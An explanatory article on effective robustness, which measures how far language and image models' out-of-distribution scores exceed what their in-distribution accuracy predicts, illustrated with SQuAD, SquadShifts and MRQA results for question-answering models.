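# Effective robustness of pretrained language models: accuracy under distribution shift beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts

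## What effective robustness is and how it is calculated

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model performs on data from a new source, relative to what its performance on familiar data predicts. Developers usually tune a model on labelled examples from one source and then use it on data from another, where its score is nearly always lower. Models that score higher on the familiar data also tend to score higher on the new data. When researchers plot many models' scores on the new data against their scores on the familiar data, the points often lie close to a common trend. A model's effective robustness is its height above that trend.

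*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for programs that classify photographs. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied it to language models that answer questions about a text. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict missing or upcoming words. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Turning a base model into a question-answering system requires further choices, such as how many labelled examples to show it and whether to change its weights. Any of these choices might make the system hold up better on new material specifically, or just make it better at the task everywhere.

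### In-distribution and out-of-distribution data

Data are in-distribution (ID) for a model when they come from the same source as the labelled examples used to adapt it to its task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they are for the same task but come from a different source. In question answering, the usual ID dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016. Each SQuAD example has a passage from Wikipedia, a question that a crowdworker wrote about it, and an answer that is a span of words in the passage. For a model trained on SQuAD's training questions, SQuAD's test questions are ID, while questions in the same format about Amazon product reviews are OOD.

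The main score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the predicted words that are in the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that are in the prediction), on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, if the question is how many children Robert F. Kennedy had and the reference answer is "11", a system that returns "11 kids" has a precision of one half and a recall of one. Its F1 is 67, while its score on the stricter exact-match measure is 0. When several people have answered the same question, the prediction is scored against the closest of their answers.

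The change from Wikipedia to product reviews is a natural distribution shift because the source changes and nobody edits existing examples to make them harder. Synthetic shifts involve such edits, such as adding noise to a photograph. A model's robustness to one kind of shift is a poor predictor of its robustness to the other. Taori and colleagues correlated image models' robustness to synthetic shifts with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes that an attacker computes to cause an error.

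One suspected cause of the drop in accuracy from ID to OOD data is the dataset artifact, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset without being part of the task. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiNLI, a dataset in which a model must classify how two sentences relate. Sentence pairs with negation words tend to have the label "contradiction". A model that relies on the word "not" will therefore do well on MultiNLI's own test set but badly on data where contradictions lack negation words.

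### Ways of adapting a base model

Awadalla and colleagues compared adaptation methods that differ in how much they change the base model and how much in-distribution data they use.

Span-prediction fine-tuning is the conventional method and serves as the baseline. The developer adds a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, then trains all the model's weights on SQuAD. Prompt fine-tuning also trains the existing weights but adds no layer. The model writes the answer as text, much as it produced text in pretraining. Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA train only a small set of weights and freeze the rest. Any of these methods can use the whole training set or a small sample of it. Training on a small sample, from a handful of examples to about a thousand, is called few-shot fine-tuning.

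Two other methods do not change the model's weights. With in-context learning, the developer puts a few solved examples (passage, question, answer) in the prompt before the new question. With zero-shot prompting, the prompt contains only the passage and the question. A zero-shot model has therefore not been adapted to SQuAD, and researchers dispute whether SQuAD should count as in-distribution for it.

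### Why the raw OOD score and the raw drop both mislead

Ranking models by OOD accuracy alone is a poor way to compare their robustness, because ID accuracy is a confounder. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. Model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B has 90% and 76%. B scores one point higher on the shifted set because it is a better classifier in general, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for A. A paper that reports only a higher OOD score for a new technique therefore has not shown that the technique improves robustness in particular.

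Comparing the drops is also misleading, because drops shrink as models improve. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested more than a hundred SQuAD systems on questions about Amazon reviews, which they collected by nearly the same procedure as SQuAD's. BiDAF, a system from 2016, fell from 77.2 F1 on SQuAD to 56.2 on Amazon, a drop of 21.0. BERT-Large, from 2018, fell from 92.7 to 80.8, a drop of 11.9. Judged by the size of the drop, BERT-Large is far more robust. But systems with SQuAD scores between these two had drops of intermediate size, so any system that scores 92.7 on SQuAD would be expected to have a smaller drop than BiDAF's.

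The same correction still changes conclusions in recent work. On *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images gradually, larger image models lose less accuracy than smaller ones. With ID accuracy held fixed, this advantage disappeared, and in one model family the remaining correlation between size and OOD accuracy was negative, at −0.36.

### The definition

Effective robustness replaces both raw comparisons with a prediction. Take a reference set of ordinary models, measure each on the ID and the OOD test, and fit a curve that gives the expected OOD score for any ID score x. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline of Taori and colleagues out as

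β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here logit(x) = ln(x/(1−x)), with scores as fractions between 0 and 1, and expit is its inverse, expit(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). The slope w and the intercept b come from an ordinary linear regression on the transformed scores. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = OOD score of f − β(ID score of f)

Expit converts the prediction back into an ordinary score before the subtraction, so ρ is in points of accuracy or F1. A model on the baseline trend has ρ = 0.

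The logit is used because scores can't go below 0 or above 100. A straight line fitted to raw scores will eventually predict values outside that range, and the logit avoids this by stretching the scale near both ends. Raising a score from 90 to 95 adds 0.75 on the logit scale, while raising it from 50 to 60 adds only 0.41, which fits the sense that the last few points are the hardest to gain. Some authors instead use the probit, the similarly shaped inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On the SQuAD and Amazon scores, Miller, Krauth and colleagues got an R² (the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for) of 0.89 with raw scores and 0.94 with probits.

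A model's value of ρ is relative to the reference models used to fit the line, so the same model can have different values with different reference groups. Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to "standard" models, which were trained only on the usual ImageNet training set, with no special technique for robustness. Awadalla and colleagues fitted theirs to fully fine-tuned models.

A technique can also produce a high ρ by lowering the ID score a great deal and the OOD score somewhat less, which puts the model above the trend but makes it worse on both tests. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, τ = OOD score of the model with the technique − OOD score of the same model without it. They included adversarially trained models, which learn from images that an attacker has altered. On a test of whether a classifier stays correct across neighbouring frames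 of a video, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5, meaning that adversarial training lowered their accuracy on this test on average. It is also common for a technique to improve both scores along the trend, which can give a large positive τ and a ρ of zero.

### A worked example with SQuAD and Amazon reviews

The calculation can be illustrated by hand with F1 scores published by Miller, Krauth and colleagues. On the logit scale, BiDAF and BERT-Large score 1.22 and 2.54 on SQuAD, and 0.25 and 1.44 on Amazon. The line through these two points has a slope of (1.44 − 0.25)/(2.54 − 1.22), or about 0.90, and an intercept of about −0.85. The study fitted its own line to the whole collection of systems.

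XLNet-123, for example, scored 94.9 on SQuAD. The logit of 0.949 is 2.92. Multiplying by 0.90 and subtracting 0.85 gives 1.78, and expit(1.78) is 0.856, so the line predicts a score of 85.6 on Amazon. The actual score was 85.7, so the effective robustness is 0.1.

| System | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Drop | Predicted Amazon F1 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 56.2 | 0 (by construction) |
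| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 | 63.8 | +0.3 |
| BiDAF + self-attention + ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 68.5 | +0.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 80.8 | 0 (by construction) |
| Tuned BERT-1seq Large | 93.3 | 82.5 | 10.8 | 82.1 | +0.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 85.6 | +0.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 86.0 | −4.3 |
| Humans | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 86.0 | +6.1 |

XLNet-123 has less than half of BiDAF's drop and practically the same effective robustness. The 95% interval around its Amazon score runs from 85.1 to 86.3, so a difference of 0.1 is noise. XLNet, a close relative of XLNet-123, scored slightly higher on SQuAD, but its Amazon score is about 4.3 points below the line. The score the line predicts for it is well above its 95% interval of 81.1 to 82.2. A user could not have predicted this shortfall from the two models' SQuAD scores.

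The human scores come from the researchers themselves, who answered about a thousand questions per test set. Their scores on the Amazon questions were about 6.1 points above the line, which shows that these questions are not simply harder or badly labelled. If they were, people would have lost as many points as the systems did.

Effective robustness in this example also depends on the scale of the axes. A straight line through the same two systems on raw F1 would put XLNet-123 at +1.4 and humans at +7.5, and it would predict a negative Amazon score for any system below about 42 on SQuAD. A gain of about a point can therefore result from the choice of scale.

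### How general the line is

Effective robustness is measured relative to a line that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, so it assumes that models fall close to such a line. The broadest evidence that they do comes from image models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 of them, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks, and plotted OOD against ID accuracy on the probit scale. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and tested OOD on a later re-collection of the dataset, the linear fit had an R² of 0.997. R² was 0.996 for ImageNet and its re-collection, and 0.984 for satellite images with later years as the OOD test.

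They then varied one thing at a time. Changing a model's size, regularization or optimizer moved it along the line, as did stopping training early or cutting the training set to as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. R² stayed at 0.99 in each of these experiments. More ID data therefore raised accuracy on both tests in the usual proportion.

Classical theory does not predict this regularity. It only bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by some distance between the two distributions. Such a bound allows a wide range of OOD accuracies for each ID accuracy and does not determine where in that range a model will fall.

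The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy does not hold for every shift. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose OOD slides come from a hospital the models have not seen, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracy anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. When the OOD test was CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44.

Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the ID data stayed on the original trend line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images, but formed a separate line for wildlife camera photographs. Because ImageNet's categories include CIFAR-10's, Miller, Taori and colleagues could also test ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, by restricting the possible answers. These zero-shot models lay above the original line, on another line closer to equal accuracy on both tests. Part of the usual accuracy drop therefore seems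 to come from training on the ID set itself.

Studies of language tasks have to establish how much of this carries over to language. The SQuAD-to-Amazon fit (R² = 0.94) is looser than most of the image fits, which makes a deviation of a point or two harder to interpret.

### Why there might be a line at all

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that when a weaker model classifies an image correctly, a stronger one nearly always does too. They define the dominance probability as the chance that the weaker model is right and the stronger one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs.

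Suppose that a more accurate model solves every example a less accurate one does. Then, of three models with rising accuracy, the second solves everything the first does plus an extra batch, and the third adds another batch. Each gain in ID accuracy is the new batch's share of the ID test, and each gain in OOD accuracy is the same batch's share under the new distribution. If the shift makes every batch rarer or more common by roughly the same factor, the ratio of OOD gain to ID gain is roughly the same at each step, so plotting OOD accuracy against ID accuracy gives roughly a straight line.

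Both conditions are necessary to the argument. Mania and Sra construct three nested models with ID accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% and set no limit on the size of the shift. The OOD accuracies can then be 50, 90 and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line between the other two. In a second construction, they keep the shift as small as the one measured between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but let the models err independently of one another, and the middle model is 16 points off. With that same shift and nested models, it can be at most 5.5 points off. Real models are only approximately nested, and allowing a dominance probability of up to 0.05 raises the limit to 8.4 points. These figures are worst cases, and the actual ImageNet models stay within about one point of the line on the probit scale.

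A new model can therefore leave the line in two ways. It may solve a group of examples that is much more common in the OOD data than in the ID data. Mania and Sra think this is most likely when the model was trained on a different dataset. Or it may break the nesting by getting examples right that stronger models get wrong. They guessed that CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images and stood out for its robustness, was of this kind, but did not test it. They also leave open why models resemble each other.

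Miller, Taori and colleagues offer a more schematic model that leads to a similar place. There are two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the probit of its ID accuracy is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply the spread by γ, and push the centres by an amount c in a random direction Δ. Substituting gives

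probit(OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(ID) + (c/γσ) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is tiny when d is large, because a fixed θ is almost perpendicular to a random direction. That holds only if the classifier was independent of Δ. Pretraining data from elsewhere may contain information about Δ, in which case the second term need not be small and the model can rise above the line. This is a toy model, as they stress, and its data are nothing like real photographs, let alone text. But it shows how effective robustness could come from information about the shift that the ID training set lacks. More ID data of the same kind would not supply that information.

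### What a position on or above the trend leaves open

A model on the trend may or may not be relying on dataset artifacts, so a tight line does not show that artifacts do little harm. A model that exploits artifacts should gain on the ID test, but it should lose on the OOD test only if the artifacts change there in a harmful direction. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many OOD test sets contain the same artifacts as the ID data, or at least do not change them in a harmful direction. For example, if contradictions come with negation words in both datasets, a model that counts negations does well on both and stays on the line.

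Accuracy averaged over a whole test set can also hide failures on parts of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for subsets that behave differently from the whole. They found coherent subsets, in some cases more than half of the test set, in which models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy, even though the overall trend was positive. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy training data, together with irrelevant or shortcut features, can be enough to make the overall correlation negative.

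A model above the trend may still perform poorly. Suppose a hypothetical system scores 60 F1 on SQuAD and 45 on the Amazon questions. The two-point line predicts 38.2 on the Amazon questions, so the system's effective robustness is 6.8 points, more than the human figure. It would still answer those questions far worse than BERT-Large, which has an F1 of 80.8 and an effective robustness of zero.

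## Four new test sets for SQuAD and a hundred leaderboard systems

The scores in the worked example come from Miller and colleagues, who built four new test sets for SQuAD and ran more than a hundred existing systems on them. By 2020 the best systems on SQuAD's public leaderboard scored over 40 F1 points higher than the 2016 baseline. Some of that gain might have been specific to the one test set every team competed on, or to text from Wikipedia. The leaderboard required teams to upload their systems to CodaLab, which stores the code and trained weights, so the researchers could run each entry exactly as submitted.

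### Repeating SQuAD's collection with other text

The new test sets, which later studies call SquadShifts, take their passages from four sources. For the Wikipedia set, the researchers drew 48 articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers had used. They skipped any article already in SQuAD's training or development data and used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The news set uses New York Times articles from 2015, the Reddit set uses posts from January 2016, and the Amazon set uses reviews of home and kitchen products. In every set, the researchers sampled passages to match the lengths of SQuAD's. New York Times paragraphs are short, so they merged some neighbouring ones.

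They then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used SQuAD's original interface, instructions, worker qualifications, time per task and pay, adjusted for inflation. For each paragraph, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered them independently. This produced 7,938 questions from Wikipedia articles and about 10,000 from each of the other sources.

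Earlier tests of generalization in question answering had mostly run SQuAD systems on other existing datasets, which differ from SQuAD in their text and also in who wrote the questions and under what instructions. Human F1 scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, differ by 10 points, so a system's lower score on NewsQA is weak evidence that news text itself is harder for it. Work on newer models has the same problem. In *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, Sengupta, Yin and colleagues tested large language models on specialised fields such as medicine and law without extra training, and attributed part of the models' difficulty to demands of the datasets, such as long answer spans. SquadShifts keeps the answer format the same, so a drop from the Wikipedia set to the Reddit set has to come from the text or from the questions it prompts.

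### What a lower score on a new test set consists of

Let S be the old test set and D the whole population of questions of which S is a sample, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new test set. If F is a system's score, its drop is

F(S) − F(S′) = [F(S) − F(D)] + [F(D) − F(D′)] + [F(D′) − F(S′)]

The adaptivity gap, F(S) − F(D), is how much the old test score overstates the system's performance on questions of that kind in general. It can arise from adaptive overfitting, in which teams submit many versions and keep those that score best, some of which did so by luck. The distribution gap, F(D) − F(D′), is the effect of the new source. The generalization gap, F(D′) − F(S′), is sampling error, which averaged about ±0.6 F1 on the new Wikipedia set.

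The researchers made D′ as close to D as they could for the new Wikipedia set, so a drop there would mostly reflect the adaptivity gap. Comparing two new test sets removes this gap, because it is the same on every new test set for any one system. BERT-Large, for example, scored 90.8 on the new Wikipedia questions and 80.8 on the Amazon questions, so about 10 points of its 11.9-point drop from SQuAD to Amazon are due to the change of text.

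### No sign of overfitting to the old test set

Miller and colleagues plotted each system's score on new Wikipedia questions against its score on the old ones and found a straight line, with an R² of 0.99. The average difference between a system's two scores was 1.5 F1. If years of competition had produced overfitting, the later systems would have gained less on the new questions than on the old ones, and the plot would have flattened towards the top.

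The slope of that line is 0.92, though, and the drop grows from 0.7 points for BiDAF to 2.7 for XLNet. Noise in the new answers is probably a better explanation than mild overfitting, since noise most lowers the scores of systems and people already close to perfect. The researchers who answered the questions themselves also scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia set (92.4, against 95.1 on SQuAD), and they had no leaderboard to adapt to. When the researchers removed malformed questions and wrong answers by hand, the systems' scores rose by 0.86 points on average.

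SQuAD's development set, whose answers are public, gave a similar result. Although teams constantly tune their systems on it, scores on it closely matched scores on the hidden test set for all but three systems. Those three had trained directly on the development set, so the comparison can detect contamination.

With current language models, the more likely form of contamination is that the pretraining text included SQuAD's questions and answers. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) partially checks this with four instruction-tuned OLMo models, which answered between 2.4% and 5.8% of SQuAD's questions correctly without the passages. These models evidently can't recite most of the answers, but they may still answer more accurately when the passage is familiar from pretraining than when it is new.

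### The drops on news, Reddit and Amazon text

On the other three sets the systems dropped by very different amounts, while the people's scores hardly changed.

| New test set | Mean drop, systems (F1) | Drop, humans (F1) | Slope, raw F1 | R², raw F1 | Slope, probit | R², probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
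| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

On exact match, the systems lost 5.8 points on the news set, 20.0 on Reddit and 24.8 on Amazon.

The three researchers who supplied the human scores had first practised on 500 SQuAD training questions and compared their answers with the official ones. Their scores fell by about 3 points on Reddit and Amazon, nearly the same as on the new Wikipedia questions, so the unfamiliar text lowered their scores very little beyond the effect of collecting new questions. The sample is small, and favourable because all three know SQuAD's conventions well, but even the lowest individual human score on Amazon, 91.2, is higher than every system's score.

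A slope above 1 on raw F1 means that the drop shrinks as systems improve. With a slope of 1.36, each additional point on SQuAD went with 1.36 more points on Amazon, so the drop narrowed by 0.36 points. Even so, a system that started from BERT-Large's scores and improved at that rate would reach only about 90.7 on Amazon with a perfect 100 on SQuAD. Humans score higher than that on Amazon, even though they score 95.1 on SQuAD.

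The slope also depends on the scale. On the probit scale all the slopes are below 1, and the straight line fits the Reddit and Amazon scores better. Much of the apparent catching up on raw F1 happens because the top systems have little room left to improve on SQuAD and much more on Amazon. Better systems lose fewer points when the text changes, but their shortfall from 100 grows by a larger factor. BiDAF is 22.8 points short on SQuAD and 43.8 short on Amazon, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio is 2.6 for BERT-Large and 2.8 for XLNet-123.

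The researchers also ran the systems on an adversarial version of SQuAD, where an attacker appends a distracting sentence to the passage and keeps whichever of up to five versions hurts the system most. Adversarial scores still rise with SQuAD scores, but SQuAD scores predict them less well (R² of 0.82 on the probit scale) than they predict scores on naturally different text.

### Pretrained systems near the older trend

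The leaderboard includes systems built before and after large-scale pretraining came into use for question answering. BiDAF was trained almost entirely on SQuAD. Some later systems added ELMo word representations, which come from a pretrained language model. From late 2018, teams fine-tuned whole pretrained models such as BERT. SpanBERT is a BERT variant pretrained to predict whole spans of missing words.

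| System | SQuAD | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 73.8 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF + self-attention + ELMo | 85.9 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 69.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.6 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| SpanBERT | 94.6 | 92.4 | 85.4 | 84.8 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 84.4 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Delphi (six training datasets) | 94.7 | 93.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
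| Humans | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 92.1 |

BERT-Large scores 24.6 points higher than BiDAF on the Amazon test set, but a single line fits both generations of systems fairly well. On this evidence, pretraining mostly moved systems along that line.

The fit is loose, and some BERT systems score higher on the new text than older systems with the same SQuAD score. BERT-INDEPENDENT and Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, which predates BERT, both score 86.7 on SQuAD, but the BERT system is ahead by 0.9 points on news, 2.8 on Reddit and 5.2 on Amazon. However, Conductor-net and BiDAF++ with pair2vec, neither of which uses BERT, both score 85.5 on SQuAD and differ by 7 points on Amazon (62.3 and 69.3). On Reddit, BERT-COMPOUND scores 74.8, while an ensemble of BiDAF models with ELMo scores 74.5, with a SQuAD score only 0.4 lower. Leaderboard entries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of pretraining,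 and an advantage of two or three points could easily go unnoticed in this scatter.

XLNet is the clearest outlier. It had the highest SQuAD score of all the systems and did equally well on the new Wikipedia questions, but it ranked 34th on the New York Times test set. It lost 10.7 F1 points and about 40 points of exact match there, while the related system XLNet-123 lost 2.2 F1 points. The researchers suspected that the newspaper's typographic characters caused the drop, but it remained after they converted these to plain ones. The much larger loss on exact match suggests that XLNet usually found the right part of the passage but marked the answer's boundaries wrongly. If so, its low effective robustness on news text comes more from a fault in this one submission than from a weakness in understanding newspapers.

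### Fine-tuning on six datasets instead of one

All these systems competed on SQuAD, and training on a wider range of labelled examples might have made them more robust. Miller and colleagues tested this with systems from a 2019 competition, the MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering) shared task. Entrants trained their systems on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, and the organisers evaluated the systems on twelve others. Only five entries were available and would run.

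The best of them, Delphi, scored clearly above the trend on Reddit and Amazon. It beat SpanBERT, whose SQuAD score is only 0.1 points lower, by 1.0 point on news, 2.6 on Reddit and 2.9 on Amazon. The 95% intervals around the Reddit and Amazon scores are only about ±0.6. No SQuAD leaderboard system matched Delphi on those two sets, though Delphi was still more than 4 points below the human scores.

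The researchers concluded that many of the systems with more training data had little or no additional robustness. Their full results are slightly more favorable. HierAtt and BERT-Multi-Finetune, two weaker entries with SQuAD scores of 87.8 and 87.7, scored 77.4 and 77.7 on Reddit, while BERT-COMPOUND, a SQuAD leaderboard system that also scored 87.8 on SQuAD, scored 74.8. But BERT-cased-whole-word was only 0.4 points ahead of a comparable leaderboard system on Amazon. More varied fine-tuning data therefore sometimes went with a gain of two or three points and sometimes with almost none. The five entries also differ in their training methods, so even Delphi's result can't be attributed to the data alone.

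### Failed explanations of the drops

Why do systems lose 14 points on Reddit and only 4 on the New York Times? An obvious possibility is that Reddit posts lead people to ask more questions of the kinds that systems already find hard. To test this, the researchers sorted questions into types, measured each system's F1 on every type within SQuAD, and averaged those scores using the proportions of the new test set:

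predicted score = Σₖ (share of type k in the new set) × (SQuAD score on type k)

In the paper's example, a system scores 100 on noun-phrase answers and 75 on place answers. If the original set has equal numbers of each, the system scores 87.5 overall. If the new set has 30% noun phrases and 70% places, its predicted score is 82.5, so the change in mix accounts for a drop of 5 points.

Sorting questions by answer type predicted an average loss of 2 to 3 points on Reddit, and sorting by syntactic divergence, which measures how differently the question and the sentence with the answer are built, predicted a loss of 1.9 points, but the actual loss was 14.0. Differences in the number of words or sentences per passage did not explain the drops either. Bad questions did not explain them, since removing these by hand from the Amazon set left the scores practically unchanged.

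The researchers also labelled 192 questions per set by the reasoning they required. Questions that need world knowledge to connect their wording with the passage's made up 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample. Reweighting by reasoning type still predicted almost no drop. This test is weak, because 8.3% of 192 is about 16 questions, too few to measure how well a system does on that type.

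All these calculations assume that a system does as well on a given type of question in the new text as it did in SQuAD. Their failure suggests that systems do worse on the same type of question when the passage is a Reddit post. The drops were also proportionally smaller on questions where all the crowdworkers gave the same answer, which suggests that ambiguity is part of the cause.

### Newer models on these test sets

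Few recent studies have used SquadShifts. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, used it as a side test in a study of how behaviours such as giving unsafe advice spread beyond the topic of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the 2024 model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 2,048 SQuAD questions, updating only three neighbouring layers in each run and varying the learning rate between runs. They plotted F1 on SquadShifts and on XQuAD, a cross-lingual question-answering test, against F1 on SQuAD. For each test set and each group of layers, the scores lay roughly on a line on the probit scale, and 16 of the 22 fits had an R² of at least 0.9.

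The slope depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. Runs that updated early layers gained more on the new text for each point gained on SQuAD than runs that updated late ones. The choice of layers may therefore move a model off the common trend, whereas the learning rate moved it along a line. But a steeper line is not necessarily a higher one, because it lies below the other line on one side of the point where they cross. They also used only 256 questions per test set. An interval of ±0.6 points on ten thousand questions widens to nearly ±4 on 256, although runs scored on the same questions share much of the error.

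Some evidence also suggests that newer models make the same mistakes as older ones. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) studied the effect of naturally occurring changes to SQuAD's text and found that the errors they cause in BERT-type models carry over to a significant degree to FLAN-T5, which writes its answers as text, and to large language models. Mania and Sra's explanation of the linear trend depends on this kind of overlap in errors between weaker and stronger models.

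## A study of 350 question-answering models on sixteen datasets

Nearly all the leaderboard systems in the 2020 study learned from the whole SQuAD training set and had an output layer built for the task, so their scores couldn't show whether other ways of adapting a base model follow the same trend. To test this, Awadalla and colleagues evaluated more than 350 models on SQuAD and fifteen other question-answering datasets in a December 2022 paper. Most of the choices they compared made no visible difference to effective robustness. It was clearly higher only in models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD.

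### Models, datasets and baseline

The models have between 11 million and 175 billion parameters (trainable weights) and come in three designs. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, SpanBERT and Splinter, process the whole text at once and label or classify parts of it. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT, process text from left to right and generate the next word. T5 and BART are encoder-decoder models, with one part that processes the input and another that generates the output. All of the models date from 2022 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

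The ID test was SQuAD's development set of 10,570 questions. Four of the OOD datasets are the SquadShifts sets, and the other eleven come from the MRQA competition. According to *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), the organisers wanted to know how well question-answering systems generalise to data unlike their training data, because the field still judged these systems mainly on in-domain accuracy.

| MRQA dataset | Test questions | Origin |
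|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 16,980 | *Jeopardy!* questions with Google search results |
| NaturalQuestions | 12,836 | Google queries with Wikipedia passages |
| TriviaQA | 7,785 | Trivia questions with passages found through Bing |
| HotpotQA | 5,904 | Wikipedia |
| NewsQA | 4,212 | CNN articles |
| RelationExtraction | 2,948 | Questions generated from a knowledge base |
| BioASQ | 1,504 | Medical articles |
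| DROP | 1,503 | Wikipedia |
| TextbookQA | 1,503 | Middle-school science textbooks |
| DuoRC | 1,501 | Film plots from IMDb and Wikipedia |
| RACE | 674 | English exams from China |

Several of these datasets use Wikipedia, as SQuAD does, and differ from it mainly in who wrote the questions and how. As with NewsQA, a raw drop in score can't be attributed to the text alone, but this matters less when comparing two models, since both are tested on the same questions.

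Awadalla and colleagues averaged each model's F1 over the fifteen datasets, so RACE's 674 exam questions count as much as SearchQA's 16,980. They plotted this average against F1 on SQuAD, with both axes on the logit scale.

Each fully fine-tuned model used for the baseline trend comes from a single training run. To check how much chance matters, the study includes six fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa Large with different data orders and different starting weights in the new output layer. Average effective robustness barely differed between runs. This is reassuring for a mid-sized encoder, but it doesn't show that a large decoder would be as stable.

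### Architecture and size

When fine-tuned for span prediction, the three designs lie on the same trend, so a decoder that reads only from left to right sees its score drop no more under the shift than an encoder with the same SQuAD score.

The models in this comparison also differ in their pretraining text, which might affect robustness. Differences in the text could hide an effect of architecture by canceling it out. This is not very likely, since it would have to happen in several model families at once, but the experiment can't exclude it.

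Awadalla and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested model size. They compared different sizes of BERT with one another, and did the same for GPT-2, so the design and the corpus stayed fixed within each family. They found no strong relation between the number of parameters and effective robustness. Larger models in these families are generally better at question answering, but their OOD scores rise only about as much as their SQuAD scores predict. The largest GPT-2 has only 1.5 billion parameters, though, so the result can't be extended to fine-tuned models ten or a hundred times larger.

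### Freezing most of the weights

Earlier work had given reasons to expect more from parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced a method that trains only a short sequence of artificial vectors placed before the input at each layer. Both this method and adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between frozen ones, did better than full fine-tuning when the test material went beyond the training topics. The reason remained an open question.

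*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) offered an explanation. Prompt tuning trains only artificial vectors at the input, unlike prompt fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights. It argued that if the core model is frozen, training can't distort the model's general understanding of language to memorise the quirks of one dataset. The evidence came from a T5 model trained on SQuAD and tested on six of the MRQA datasets. Full fine-tuning and prompt tuning scored nearly the same on SQuAD, at 94.9 and 94.8 F1, so any OOD difference between them is also a difference in effective robustness.

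On average, prompt tuning was ahead by 2.0 points, 71.7 to 69.7. All of that advantage came from TextbookQA, where it scored 66.8 against 54.3. On the other five datasets, the differences ranged from −1.8 to +1.2 points, and the two averages were 72.7 and 72.8. Scores also varied most between runs on TextbookQA, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 3.7 points. The 12.5-point gap is too large for that variation alone to explain, but one dataset out of six is weak evidence for a general claim.

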